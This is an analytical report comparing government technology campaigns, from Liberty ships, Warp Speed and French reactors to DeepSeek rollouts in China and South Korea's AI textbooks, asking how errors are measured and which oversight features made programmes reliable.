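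Databases of this kind also count episodes, so all of Robodebt's false debts could appear as a single entry, as could a chatbot being rude to one customer. In the argument about Australian roof fires, there was at least a count of installations. Nobody publishes how many benefit letters, police summaries or school reports AI systems handle in a year, so ten reported failures could mean ten in a thousand or ten in a billion.

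### Why a wrong answer goes unnoticed

The signal at Wenzhou wrongly showed green for some time before anyone was hurt, and it looked like any other green light. AI systems often fail in the same way. A model that can't read a smudged date may still return one in the correct format, so the next clerk has no reason to check it. Unlike the signal fault, which led to a collision, the wrong date leads to a slightly wrong payment that the recipient may attribute to the rules.

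Suppose an AI tool makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 benefit files. One in five of the people affected notices, and half of those complain. Staff trace one complaint in five to the AI tool rather than to the claimant or a colleague. The office therefore records 20 errors, and its manager honestly reports an error rate of 0.02% when the true rate is 1%. If the office then makes complaining easier and trains its staff to recognise AI mistakes, its recorded errors might rise tenfold.

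In some kinds of work, errors are hard to define. Relins and Birks (2026) make this argument about British policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. Testers could count the errors of older face-matching systems because each match was either right or wrong. A general model that summarises a witness statement might get every sentence right but leave out a detail that clears the suspect. Relins and Birks conclude that police should pause operational use of general-purpose models until an independent national body has gathered adequate evidence.

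Their argument is strongest for summaries and judgements and much weaker for routine tasks. Copying a date into a file has a right answer, whatever kind of model does it. For summaries, a police force could have two experienced officers summarise a sample of statements without seeing the AI's version, then compare what each summary left out. That would be slow, and the officers would sometimes disagree, but officers already disagree about each other's summaries. So the lack of a perfect standard is a reason to spend more on checking, but perhaps not a sufficient reason to stop.

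Staff need someone to report even an obvious error to. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) describes a "governance vacuum" in which the IT, security, legal and purchasing departments each have a defined job, but none is responsible for front-line use of AI. It also describes employees who use AI tools without permission. If one of them found a serious mistake, they would have to admit to unauthorized use in order to report it. The paper categorizes problems found in earlier research and has no new data on how common they are, though the reluctance of unauthorized users to report mistakes follows almost directly from their incentives.

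### Monitoring by campaign

Campaigns and honest monitoring can go together. China built its pollution monitoring network through a campaign, with numerical targets, deadlines and pressure from the top. The central government ordered 74 heavily polluting cities to connect their stations by 1 January 2013, another 116 by 1 January 2014, and the remaining 177 by November 2014. This brought in about 1,500 stations in roughly two years, on a budget of a little over 2 billion yuan. Half of the first 74 cities finished early. A voluntary scheme probably would not have gotten cities to expose their own false figures that quickly.

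Other campaigns have added monitoring after something went wrong. Australia's insulation programme, despite its failures, produced the industry's first nationally accredited training. It also ran a very cheap check, writing to every address for which an installer had claimed money to ask whether the work had been done. In reply, 2,883 households said they had no new insulation. The letters worked because they bypassed the installers and asked people who had nothing to gain from a false answer. Governments that set up monitoring before the rollout, as in some vaccine programmes, have had better results still.

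The pollution campaign had several advantages that an AI version would lack. An instrument can measure particles in the air without relying on anyone's judgment. The central government also wanted the true figure, partly because the US Embassy in Beijing had been publishing its own hourly readings since 2008, and they were usually worse than the official ones. Once the readings went straight to Beijing, officials had to tamper with the monitors to cheat. Officials in Xi'an were caught in 2016 stuffing cotton yarn into them, and a court sent several of the officials to prison.

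Automatic logs from every AI system would record what the system did, but not whether it was right. A closer counterpart to the embassy's monitor would be a central team that slips letters with known answers into each office's ordinary post. Ten letters a month to 1,000 offices would give 120,000 results a year. If the systems were right 95% of the time, the team would know the national error rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but any single office's rate only to within about four points. Staff would have to be kept from recognising the planted letters, and the method would suit benefit claims far better than witness statements. A government could set a date for starting these checks as easily as it sets one for adoption.

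## Which campaigns produced reliable technology, and how?

The United States built cargo ships at record speed in the Second World War and later developed coronavirus vaccines in under a year. France moved most of its electricity supply to nuclear power in about 15 years. In each case the government set a target and a date, its top leaders supported the effort, and most of the resulting technology worked. These campaigns had fewer implementers than a typical campaign: a few dozen shipyards, six vaccine developers and one electricity company.

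All three programmes had serious faults. Some hulls split, the vaccines had rare side effects that the trials missed, and corrosion helped shut almost half of France's reactors in 2022. But people outside the production line looked for such faults, and somebody had the power and money to act on them.

### Ships that broke in the cold

In 1941 German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them, and the United States began mass-producing a plain cargo vessel, the Liberty ship. Yards had built about 2,700 by 1945. The early ones took around 230 days each to build, but by 1943 the average was about six weeks. Much of the speed came from welding, which let yards join large prefabricated sections instead of riveting a hull plate by plate.

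The engine, by contrast, was deliberately old-fashioned. It was a nearly obsolete type of steam engine, with boilers based on an 1899 design. According to *Workhorse of the Fleet*, a history from the American Bureau of Shipping, which set hull standards, many manufacturers could make this equipment, and parts were interchangeable between ships. Many seagoing engineers already knew how to run it.

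The engines served well, but some hulls broke. On 16 January 1943 the Schenectady, a tanker from the same emergency programme, snapped in two at its dock in Portland, Oregon, days after its sea trials. The water was calm and the air was about −3°C. People heard the crack a mile away, according to *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from the British welding institute TWI.

How common such failures were depends on what counts as a fracture. A board of investigation reported in 1944 on 2,993 ships, of which 432 had fractures. In 95 ships the cracks had reached the main structure of the hull, and five ships had broken in two. The board's final report, in 1946, covered 4,694 ships. Of these, 970 (21%) had cracked, but only 25 had fractured completely across the deck or bottom. Eight ships were lost and 26 people died. Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* defends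 the Schenectady's builder with the final figures, which do show that disasters were rare. The University of Cambridge's *Fracture* says about 30% of early Liberty ships suffered "catastrophic" fractures. That share is plausible for cracks of any size but far too high for broken ships.

The Coast Guard, which was responsible for merchant ship safety, had asked for the investigation. From November 1943 it also told repairers to send samples of fractured plate to the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory. *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships* (Williams and Ellinger, 1949) describes tests on plates from 48 ships, one of which had cracked a minute after its launch.

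Most of the plates met the yards' purchase specification. Inspectors had checked the steel's chemistry and pulled samples until they broke to measure their strength. Williams and Ellinger instead notched small bars of the steel, cooled or warmed them, and measured how much energy each bar absorbed when a pendulum broke it. Steel that absorbs very little is brittle. They took 15 foot-pounds (about 20 joules) as the dividing line and found the temperature at which each plate crossed it.

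Every plate in which a crack had started was brittle below 21°C, and some were brittle well above that. Most of the ships had broken at temperatures between −1°C and 4°C. Among the thinner plates, those where cracks started became brittle when cooled below 44°C on average, and those where cracks stopped became brittle below 12°C. So the yards were building with steel that would crack at a sharp corner in ordinary winter weather, and the purchase test could not detect this. In June 1945 the laboratory told the Coast Guard that such tests were "wholly inadequate" for buying steel.

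The cracks began at square hatch corners, roughly cut ladder openings and bad welds. In a riveted ship a crack often stops at the edge of a plate, but a weld makes neighbouring plates continuous, so a crack can run through the seam, as the University of Kiel's *The Liberty Ships* explains.

By August 1943 the laboratory had suggested smoother corners and some way of stopping cracks. Yards then cut slots along the decks and covered them with riveted straps, which worked very well. In 1945 the American Bureau of Shipping and government agencies recommended rounded hatch corners and more riveted seams. The fracture rate fell to about 5% after the design changes, according to the University of Cambridge. Part of that fall was probably because newer ships had been through fewer winters and welders had gained experience.

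The steel itself was slower to change. Kobayashi notes in *Brittle fracture of Liberty Ships* that investigators underrated the problem at first and that tougher welding steel went into production only after the war. The Mariners' Museum reports that two tankers broke up off Cape Cod in February 1952, killing 13 men, although both had the four required crack arrestors.

Yards in a hurry also misaligned some engines, which wore out bearings. Maintenance suffered because ships often had to be ready to leave port at any moment, so crews could not clean the boilers. Accepting these problems was probably the right choice for ships that a submarine might sink the following month. The designers had planned for about five years of service, but some Liberty ships were still carrying cargo in the 1960s.

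### Building the vaccine factories first

The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. The program aimed for 300 million doses of a coronavirus vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. It supported six vaccines based on three techniques, two of which had never been used in a licensed vaccine, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

Drug companies normally wait for good trial results before paying for large-scale production, because a failed vaccine would leave them with useless stock. Warp Speed had them start production during the trials and covered much of the possible loss. GAO puts commitments by the end of 2020 at about $13 billion, and *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* gives more than $18 billion for development and advance purchases.

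Suppose early production costs $1 billion per vaccine, and each vaccine has a one-in-three chance of working. Starting early wastes about $667 million per vaccine on average, but a successful one reaches the public months sooner. With six vaccines, the chance that at least one works is $1 - (2/3)^6$, or 91%, if their outcomes are independent. They weren't fully independent, because all six targeted the same viral protein. Officials had spread them over three techniques partly to reduce the risk that they would all fail for the same reason.

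Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief scientist, said it had worked out "the parts we can accelerate and those we shouldn't", according to Simunaci, in *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*. The large human trials were in the second group. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled 43,548 people and Moderna 30,420, and both trials began on 27 July 2020. Half the volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo, and neither they nor the staff assessing them knew which. With two groups of equal size, a vaccine's efficacy is roughly

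$$E = 1 - \frac{\text{cases among the vaccinated}}{\text{cases in the placebo group}}.$$

| Vaccine | Volunteers | Cases, vaccine group | Cases, placebo group | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | 43,548 | 8 | 162 | 95% |
| Moderna | 30,420 | 11 | 185 | 94% |
| Johnson & Johnson (one dose) | 44,325 | 66 | 193 | 66% |

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had decided in advance that a vaccine must be at least 50% effective, with the low end of the margin of error above 30%. CureVac, a German company outside the programme, used the same general technique as Pfizer and Moderna but fell short at 47%. An independent board of doctors and statisticians monitored the trials that the programme supported. Pfizer ran its trial without that support and had its own independent committee. The companies didn't know which volunteers had received their vaccine, which made it harder for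 them to bias the results.

President Trump had said that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November 2020. The FDA wanted at least half the volunteers in each trial to have been followed for two months after their last dose, which ruled out authorisation by then. The agency published the requirement on 6 October despite the White House's objections. It authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December, Moderna's a week later and Johnson & Johnson's on 27 February 2021.

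The added risk was partly financial and partly in how the vaccines were tested. GAO found that at least half the companies began human trials before finishing certain animal studies, relying partly on data from similar vaccines. One company reviewed trial data in three weeks instead of the usual six months. Another chose a dose that might have been higher than necessary, because it had no time to find the smallest effective one.

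The programme fell short of expectations. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021. Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million by the end of 2020, which BioCentury noted was about ten times too high. Officials had also hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by New Year but reached fewer than 3 million. Vaccination was the part of the programme most like an ordinary campaign, because it depended on thousands of hospitals, pharmacies and local health departments. It started badly but improved a great deal in the spring.

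### Side effects too rare for a trial

Even a very large trial can miss very rare harms. In Pfizer's vaccine trial, about 21,700 people received roughly 43,000 doses of the vaccine. After the rollout began, American monitors found 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, per million doses. At that rate, there was about a 60% chance that no cases would occur in the trial. The trial also excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines, which made a case even less likely.

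Moderna's vaccine caused severe allergic reactions at a rate of 2.5 per million doses. More than 70% of these reactions to the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines came within 15 minutes, and clinics asked people to wait that long before going home. In April 2021 regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days after six women among nearly 7 million recipients developed an unusual type of blood clot. Monitoring later linked the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines to heart inflammation, mostly in young men.

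Regulators could catch six cases in 7 million because they already ran a national system for reporting suspected vaccine reactions. They had also added a phone-based survey of newly vaccinated people. Neither relied on manufacturers to report problems with their own vaccines.

The same regulator, the FDA, was much laxer with coronavirus tests. *The Covid-19 pandemic in the United States*, an invited commentary, argues that its emergency approvals gave test makers "free rein". That is one critic's judgement, but the comparison is useful because the entry rules differed while the agency, year and emergency were the same.

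Warp Speed was less good at maintenance. *Maintaining Warp Speed* (O'Leary, Barnes-Weise and colleagues, 2023) praises the programme for giving each vaccine a leader who could make decisions and release money quickly, but notes that it then turned to buying and distributing doses and neglected the next generation of vaccines. The health department had not dealt with the loss of specialised defence staff when it took over fully at the start of 2022, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022).

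### France's standard reactors

In March 1974, months after oil prices quadrupled, French prime minister Pierre Messmer announced a rapid expansion of nuclear power. Électricité de France (EDF), the state electricity company, ordered reactors in large batches of nearly identical design. By 1990 it was running about 50 of them, including a few ordered before the announcement, and nuclear power's share of French electricity had risen from about 8% to about 75%. None of these reactors has had a meltdown. France's two partial meltdowns, in 1969 and 1980, were at older gas-cooled reactors.

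The programme did less well on cost. Arnulf Grubler argued in 2010 that later French reactors had cost far more per unit of capacity than early ones, even though EDF was repeating its designs. Researchers who later used official accounts found a smaller increase, and evidence that costs fell when EDF built the same model again. So standardisation probably saved money, and moving to bigger and newer models lost some of those savings.

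EDF also credits a standardised fleet with improving safety, since engineers can apply the lessons of one plant to all its copies. But the copies also share any defects in the design. In late 2021, technicians carrying out the ten-year inspection of a reactor at Civaux, in western France, found cracks near welds in the safety injection system, which would supply emergency cooling water to the reactor after a leak. France's nuclear safety regulator, ASN, explained that engineers had not expected stress corrosion there because the pipes are made of a stainless steel thought to resist it.

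Inspectors soon found similar cracks in sister reactors and in one reactor of a different model. EDF shut down about 15 reactors or extended their existing shutdowns. After more than 110 laboratory examinations, it traced the cracks mainly to the shape of the pipes and the stresses from heat and movement in them. The 16 most susceptible reactors were the four of the newest model and 12 of the previous model. The 32 smallest reactors were much less vulnerable because most were built to earlier designs with different pipe layouts, so the differences between models limited the problem. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International called this the "mixed blessings" of building in series.

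EDF's nuclear output in France fell by 81.7 terawatt-hours (23%) in 2022, to 279, according to its *Universal Registration Document 2022*. In November only 30 of the 56 reactors were running (Power Technology, 2023). EDF estimated that lower nuclear output would reduce its earnings by about €29 billion, according to Energia.gr's *French EDF faces 29b hit to profits resulting from nuclear output decline* (2022). Corrosion caused only part of the lost output. The ASN commissioners noted that many reactors would have been shut anyway for a planned overhaul of the fleet and for maintenance that EDF had postponed in the pandemic.

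The regulator warned in 2013 that France needed enough spare generating capacity to cope with a fault common to several reactors. France did not have enough in 2022, and the shortage came during Europe's gas crisis. EDF still stopped the reactors, though it lost money every day they stood idle. EDF (2022) reported that it was buying pipes from European steelmakers and that dozens of welders had received special training. The company decided to replace the vulnerable pipes in whole groups of reactors instead of mending cracks one at a time. By 2024 output was back at about the 2021 level.

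EDF's next design shows that going slowly doesn't guarantee good work either. EDF began building a single reactor of this type at Flamanville, in Normandy, in 2007 and connected it to the grid in December 2024, about 12 years late. Around 100 welds in its main steam and water pipes needed repair. EDF wanted to wait until after start-up to repair eight of the hardest to reach, but the regulator refused. The welders had little recent practice, since EDF had finished its previous reactor in France years before.

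### What the three had in common

Four features recur in these programmes, though not all of them were there at the start.

| Programme | Acceptance test the implementer couldn't waive | Independent investigators | One accountable owner | Money for repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | Yes, but it missed brittle steel | Yes, from 1943 | Yes, a federal shipping agency | Yes |
| Warp Speed | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a leader for each vaccine | Yes, then less |
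| French reactors | Yes | Yes, increasingly | Yes, EDF | Yes |
| Chinese steel, 1958 | No | No | No | Little |
| East German robots | No | Yes, but without power to stop the plan | Yes | Little |
| HealthCare.gov | No, officials launched without the full test | Yes, but warnings went astray | No | Yes |
| Robodebt | No | Yes, but officials misled one | Yes | Not until courts intervened |
| Australian insulation | No | Mostly after the deaths | Yes | Yes, afterwards |

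The successes and failures differ most in their acceptance tests. Officials could open HealthCare.gov without a full test, and the Soviet ministries, the East German combines and the Australian welfare department largely judged their own work. By contrast, the FDA could delay a vaccine that the president wanted, and ASN could keep Flamanville shut. But even a compulsory test can pass a bad product for years if it measures the wrong property, as happened with the Liberty ships.

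Several of the failed campaigns also had independent investigators, so their presence alone explains little. East German inspectors reported how badly the robots ran, but the targets did not change. In Australia, the ombudsman who examined Robodebt depended on what the departments told him. The Coast Guard's laboratory, by contrast, had physical samples of the broken ships, and the agencies that received its findings could order changes to every hull.

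Having a single owner seems to matter least. Robodebt had one, and so did the railway at Wenzhou, where the ministry that wanted fast trains also approved the signals. An owner helps when a fault appears because somebody has to decide to stop, but an owner that also judges its own system can just as easily hide the fault. EDF decided to stop within weeks, whereas unclear leadership on HealthCare.gov delayed that decision until after the launch.

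Repair funding affects how long faults last, but it doesn't prevent them. HealthCare.gov had several of the failed campaigns' weaknesses but recovered in two months because the government paid for a rescue. Many of China's 1970s biogas digesters stayed broken, even though they were simpler machines.

### Where the comparison is weak

These three campaigns were chosen because they succeeded, so they can't prove that the four features cause reliability. Other campaigns may have failed with all four or succeeded without any. The features also came partly from wealth and time. A government that can spend $13 billion on vaccines can afford separate inspectors, while China in 1958 had few spare metallurgists to send to the villages.

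In the 1970s, France's nuclear regulator was a small office in the industry ministry, which was promoting the programme. It became legally independent only in 2006, after EDF had built the whole standard fleet. Independence can therefore help explain how France handled the cracks, but not why the reactors worked in the first place.

A rival explanation is that these governments mostly scaled up technology that already worked. France licensed its reactor design from the American company Westinghouse, which had built similar plants, and the Liberty ship used an old engine design. Failed campaigns often expanded before the technology or the workers were ready. East German factories copied robots while engineers were still testing the prototypes, and China's leaders put millions of beginners to work as smelters. Warp Speed is the best evidence against this explanation, because it relied on techniques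 that no licensed vaccine had used. But researchers had worked on those techniques for years, and the vaccines had to pass a strict trial before the public could receive them.

Having few implementers may matter as much. Officials can closely supervise six companies or one utility, and with some effort a few dozen shipyards, but they could not have supervised hundreds of thousands of furnaces that way. Warp Speed ran into trouble at the vaccination stage, when it began to depend on thousands of separate clinics.

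All three programmes also had unusually clear measures of success. Outsiders could count how many hulls broke, how many reactors fed the grid and how many trial volunteers caught the disease, without asking the implementer. Robodebt had no such measure, because false debts and true ones looked the same on a computer screen.

But clear measures were not enough. Cracks formed inside French pipes while the reactors were running normally, and brittle steel passed every inspection until the weather turned cold. Chinese steelworks could have tested village iron for sulphur in 1958, since the chemistry was well known, but the government counted the iron anyway because nobody had the authority to refuse it.

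## How have government AI mandates performed so far?

Most government AI mandates are only a year or two old, and most figures on them come from the bodies carrying them out. These figures usually count installations, users or industries. Less evidence comes from people with no target to meet: auditors, doctors, researchers who ran controlled trials, and reporters who interviewed sellers and staff.

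A rollout can go badly because the model gives wrong answers, because the tool can't reach the right records or doesn't fit the work, or because staff haven't been trained to know when to trust it. A deadline seldom causes these faults by itself, but it can leave too little time to fix them.

### DeepSeek in city halls

In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and that anyone could download and run. Local governments rushed to install it seven months before the AI Plus plan, though they had no national quota to fill. Thome (2025), in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, cites a Chinese think tank's count of at least 72 local governments that had done so by early March. Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China's Cities Roll Out 'AI Public Servants'* describes deployments from Hohhot in the north to Guangzhou in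 the south.

Guangzhou reported one of the few measured benefits. The city government says that after it connected DeepSeek "and other new technologies" to its hotline for residents' complaints, the average wait fell by 43%, and that 97% of calls now reach the right department. The city assessed its own results, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from DeepSeek. But a hotline suits this kind of tool, because the telephone system records waiting times and misrouted calls tend to come back.

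The best-known verdict on the rush is that adoption was "shallow, narrow, and slow". The phrase is the headline of an issue of ChinAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter about Chinese AI. In that issue, Ding introduced his translation of an article by Erica Zhao for Leiphone, a Chinese technology news site. Zhao had interviewed vendors of "all-in-one machines", which are servers sold with DeepSeek already installed. The phrase therefore summarizes a trade reporter's interviews with vendors, not a survey of users.

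Only one leading supplier could name a repeat customer, a research institute that bought two more machines. Vendors said that, starting in April, enquiries fell from hundreds a day to little more than ten. They had often announced that an application was ready before adapting it to the customer's needs, which could take months of testing and on-site repairs. According to Zhao, the state firms and local governments that bought first wanted to be able to say they had adopted DeepSeek, and paid little attention to the software or to whether the full model or a smaller "distilled" one was better value.

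Machine sales could have slumped while officials kept using AI, because an office with spare capacity has no reason to buy a second machine, and a city can put one model on a shared government network, as Hohhot did. Ding had also argued since 2024 that China is slow to spread new technology, so the story suited his thesis. Even so, the vendors said demand was weak, though they had reason to talk it up.

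These accounts attribute the disappointing results to problems with integration and to buyers who cared more about announcing the tool than using it, not to DeepSeek's model. China's internet regulator seems to have drawn a similar lesson. In its guide for government offices, translated by CSET as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, the regulator encourages them to use AI for paperwork and forecasting but warns against adopting models carelessly, and it tells lower levels to use the systems of those above them. According to Fu, the regulator's chief engineer, Sun Weimin, had said in April 2025 that large models were overhyped and still some way from being real production tools.

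### DeepSeek in hospitals

More than 300 Chinese hospitals had installed DeepSeek by April 2025. That month, the ophthalmologist Tien Yin Wong of Tsinghua University and three colleagues asked in the medical journal *JAMA* whether this was "too fast, too soon". They worried that the model could produce plausible but false statements and that a busy doctor might accept them. They added that a hospital running the model on its own servers must secure it itself, which many hospitals are poorly equipped to do.

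Vendors told Zhao about more mundane obstacles. Large hospitals might have too many staff for one machine, and small ones might have record systems too old to connect to it. If a hospital's 2,000 doctors each use the tool for three minutes an hour, on average 100 of them will be using it at once. A machine that serves 50 will then be slow all day, but managers could still announce that the hospital had deployed DeepSeek.

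Wong and his colleagues warned about what might happen but did not count injuries, and the number of hospitals with the model does not measure how often doctors relied on it. Their strongest point is that hospitals installed the model before anyone had measured how its use affected diagnoses. The risk they described came partly from the model's errors and partly from the speed of installation, since a pilot would have shown how often doctors caught those errors.

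### What does the 80% figure count?

In late 2026 Chinese officials began to cite a much higher figure, an AI penetration rate of more than 80% in the country's key industries. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) attributes it to data from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency. Neither Xinhua nor the Economic Information Daily, in *从"用得上"到"用得好"* (2026), says what the 80% is a share of. The People's Daily, in *人工智能赋能千行百业* (2026), reports the rate alongside a statement that 20 industries, including steel, cars and medicines, have built more than 1,000 AI applications.

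The 80% figure doesn't measure progress towards AI Plus's 2027 goal of 70%, because it covers "AI" in "key industries" while the goal covers smart devices and software agents. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that the 2027 goal also has no set measure. That leaves room for convenient counting, as happened with East Germany's robots.

Other counts are far lower, or at least easier to interpret.

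| Figure | Who produced it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80%, late 2026 | NDRC | "Overall penetration" in "key industries", with no published definition |
| Nearly 95%, 2026 | 51job, a recruitment company | Firms that have begun to use AI to any degree |
| 31%, 2026 | 51job | Firms that use AI deeply, across departments |
| 34.2%, first half of 2026 | Official statistics | Use of AI in "key scenarios" at larger manufacturers |
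| Over 30%, end of 2025 | Industry ministry | Large industrial firms that have adopted AI |
| 10.6%, September 2026 | A researcher at an institute under the industry ministry | Larger manufacturers that use large models to change how they work |

The reported rate of AI adoption depends heavily on how adoption is defined. In the 51job survey, reported in Eastmoney's *报告：近95%的企业已不同程度开启AI应用* (2026), about 95% of firms had started using AI to some degree. That figure includes about 41% where a few employees were trying AI on their own and another 23% where some departments used it routinely. Excluding both groups leaves about 31%.

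The two figures on manufacturers come from the Economic Daily's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026). Yicai's *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过1/3* (2026) also reports that a spokesman for the statistics bureau put use in key scenarios at over a third. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, gave the figure for the end of 2025 in RTHK's *AI 'is now at the core of China's industrial strategy'* (2026).

If the 80% is a share of firms, and AI is used by 30% of manufacturers and every firm in the other key industries, then $0.3m + (1-m) = 0.8$, where $m$ is the manufacturers' share of all the firms. This makes $m$ about 29%, yet the industries that the People's Daily names are all manufacturing. So either the key industries include only the most advanced factories, or the 80% counts something other than firms. It could be the share of industries, or of stages of production, in which at least one firm uses AI.

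An earlier estimate cited by officials had a similar problem. In August 2025 the NDRC cited the market researcher IDC's estimate that the share of industrial firms using large models and agents had risen from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. China Innovation Watch says a nearly fivefold rise in one year needs scrutiny. The later figure of 10.6% for larger manufacturers suggests that IDC surveyed unusually keen firms or counted very light use. Light use is widespread outside China too. China Innovation Watch compares IDC's estimate with a global McKinsey survey from 2025, in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one function but only 23% were scaling up agents.

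Growth is also hard to see in the official numbers. Li said in March that more than 30% of large industrial firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Nine months later, with the national drive under way, the Economic Daily again reported "more than 30%", this time for larger manufacturers. The two groups of firms differ slightly, and the rounding could hide several points of growth, but a jump to 40% would probably have been reported.

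Some of the AI in Chinese factories clearly works, and none of these numbers shows that it works badly overall. During the November shopping festival, robots did almost a quarter of the picking at a warehouse near Tianjin, according to the Economic Information Daily. A ministry could collect that kind of measure of work done from thousands of sites. The 80% figure reflects a failure of measurement, which leaves Beijing as unsure as anyone else about which industries need help.

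### Can China absorb the technology?

Ding and Sheehan both doubt that AI Plus will succeed, but for different reasons, and they would expect different things to happen next.

Ding (2024), in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, argues that China has long been better at producing new technology than at spreading it. He treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose benefits arrive only as thousands of ordinary businesses reorganise around it. In his account, the United States rose after 1870 less by inventing new industries than by adapting machine tools to almost every existing one. China, by contrast, was slow to adopt industrial software, sensors and robots. In 2018 over 85% of American firms used cloud computing, more than twice the Chinese share. China's human resources ministry reported a shortage of five million AI workers, and Chinese universities and companies write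 far fewer research papers together than American ones do. Ding admits that light use of AI is common everywhere; in a 2024 survey, only 7% of Americans used ChatGPT daily.

Sheehan disagrees about the past, arguing that China has spent 20 years using borrowed and home-grown technology to move into more advanced industries, and has done it very well. He doubts AI Plus because of present conditions. Local governments are short of cash, and private investors remember the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020. AI is also harder to install than the apps that restaurants and nail salons joined during Internet Plus, because a firm has to rebuild its procedures around the model. That takes either its own skilled staff or a specialised start-up. The start-ups lack funding, and the state-owned firms that Beijing can most easily order to adopt AI are not known for technical talent.

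If Sheehan is right, adoption should speed up when the economy and venture capital recover, and the richest cities should already be ahead. If Ding is right, weak cloud services and a shortage of skills will hold back firms even in rich cities and good years. Ding's figures are old, and downloadable models have since made AI much cheaper to try, but the cloud gap has lasted. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* cites an estimate that puts cloud use at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. The Wire China (2026) reports that China's AI adoption also remains well below American levels.

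Sheehan also considers why his doubts might be wrong. Private firms could copy what works in richer cities such as Shenzhen and Shanghai, which can still afford to experiment. Investment fell for unusual reasons, including the crackdown and the pandemic lockdowns, so it could rebound. No other country has as many factories so close to the people who build robots. Some useful measures, such as opening up publicly funded data or giving students credit for open-source contributions, cost the government almost nothing. Judges might read the plan as a hint to let AI companies train on copyrighted work. Even so, he expects that if AI does spread quickly, it will be because of a recovery, better technology or stubborn entrepreneurs, and that the plan will deserve little credit.

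Chinese specialists mostly cite scale as a reason for optimism. Li Shupin, who works at the institute behind the 10.6% figure, told the Economic Daily that China's complete set of industries gives AI more places to prove itself and its huge market gives faster feedback. An Yun, of the research firm CCIDsmart, told the same newspaper that having many possible uses doesn't automatically improve the technology, because somebody has to feed the results back to developers. In China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, attributes slow adoption in factories mainly to strict requirements for data and reliability, varied production lines and cost, rather than to weak models.

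Yang's diagnosis is the most useful one for judging the mandate, because relaxing a reliability requirement to meet a deadline lets bad parts through. A factory that refuses an AI inspector that misses too many cracks lowers the penetration rate, but it is right to refuse.

The *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 100 senior managers in mainland China and Hong Kong, 70% of them chief executives or heads of technology or information. Results from AI were uneven, but most of the managers planned to spend more on it over the next three years. They had usually approved the earlier spending, so their plans to spend more are weak evidence that it paid off.

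A rollout could also cause problems even if it meets its targets. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, shares the worry about cash and duplicated local projects, but thinks the harder case for Beijing is one in which AI spreads so fast that graduates lose jobs before the government can respond. Penetration rates would not measure those job losses.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

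South Korea's AI textbooks reached schools on schedule and lost their official status five months later. The education ministry approved 76 titles at the end of November 2024, about three months before the school year began. Speaking to the news site Rest of World in 2025, National Assembly member Kang Kyung-sook compared this schedule with the one for printed textbooks.

| Stage | Printed textbooks | AI textbooks |
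|---|---|---|
| Development | 18 months | 12 months |
| Review | 9 months | 3 months |
| Preparation in schools | 6 months | 3 months |

South Korea's education ministry allowed about half as much time for its AI textbooks as for printed ones, although the AI textbooks were more complicated. More than 50,000 people had signed a petition against the plan, partly over screen time, and in January 2025 the ministry dropped the requirement for the first year and let schools choose. About a third of schools signed up. The rate was 98% in Daegu, where the education office strongly backed the textbooks, and 8% in Sejong. Schools in both cities teach the same national curriculum, so the gap mostly reflects what their education offices wanted. A national adoption rate would hide that gap, and it would not measure whether pupils benefited.

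Pupils and teachers told Rest of World that South Korea's AI textbooks contained factual errors and had technical faults that delayed lessons. They also said teachers had extra work keeping 30 pupils on task on 30 tablets. The number of schools using the textbooks fell from 4,095 in the first term to 2,095 in the second. In August 2025, after a change of government, the National Assembly reclassified the textbooks as supplementary material. Schools must use official textbooks, which the state pays for, but supplementary material is optional and schools have to fund it themselves.

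The government had spent more than 1.2 trillion won (about $850 million) and the publishers about 800 billion won. Publishers went to court over the reversal. The public spending comes to almost 300 million won for each school that ever used the textbooks, though some of it paid for equipment and teacher training that schools can still use. President Lee Jae-myung's government has continued to promote AI education by other means.

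This is the clearest case so far of a deadline causing the harm. Software that adapts exercises to a pupil's mistakes was not new, and ordinary testing would have found many of the faults. With another year, the publishers could have fixed them and teachers could have practised with the final versions. Politics also mattered. The opposition voted to downgrade the textbooks in December 2024, before any class had used them, and the acting president vetoed the bill. Even a flawless product might therefore have lost its status. But teachers who found the textbooks useful would have been harder to overrule, and use would probably not have halved within a year if schools had valued them.

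### Elsa at the drug regulator

On 8 May 2025, the commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration, Marty Makary, ordered every part of the agency to have a generative AI tool for its staff by 30 June. The agency launched the tool, called Elsa and running on Anthropic's Claude model, on 2 June and announced that it was ahead of schedule and under budget. One reviewer in the pilot said that it did in minutes work that used to take three days.

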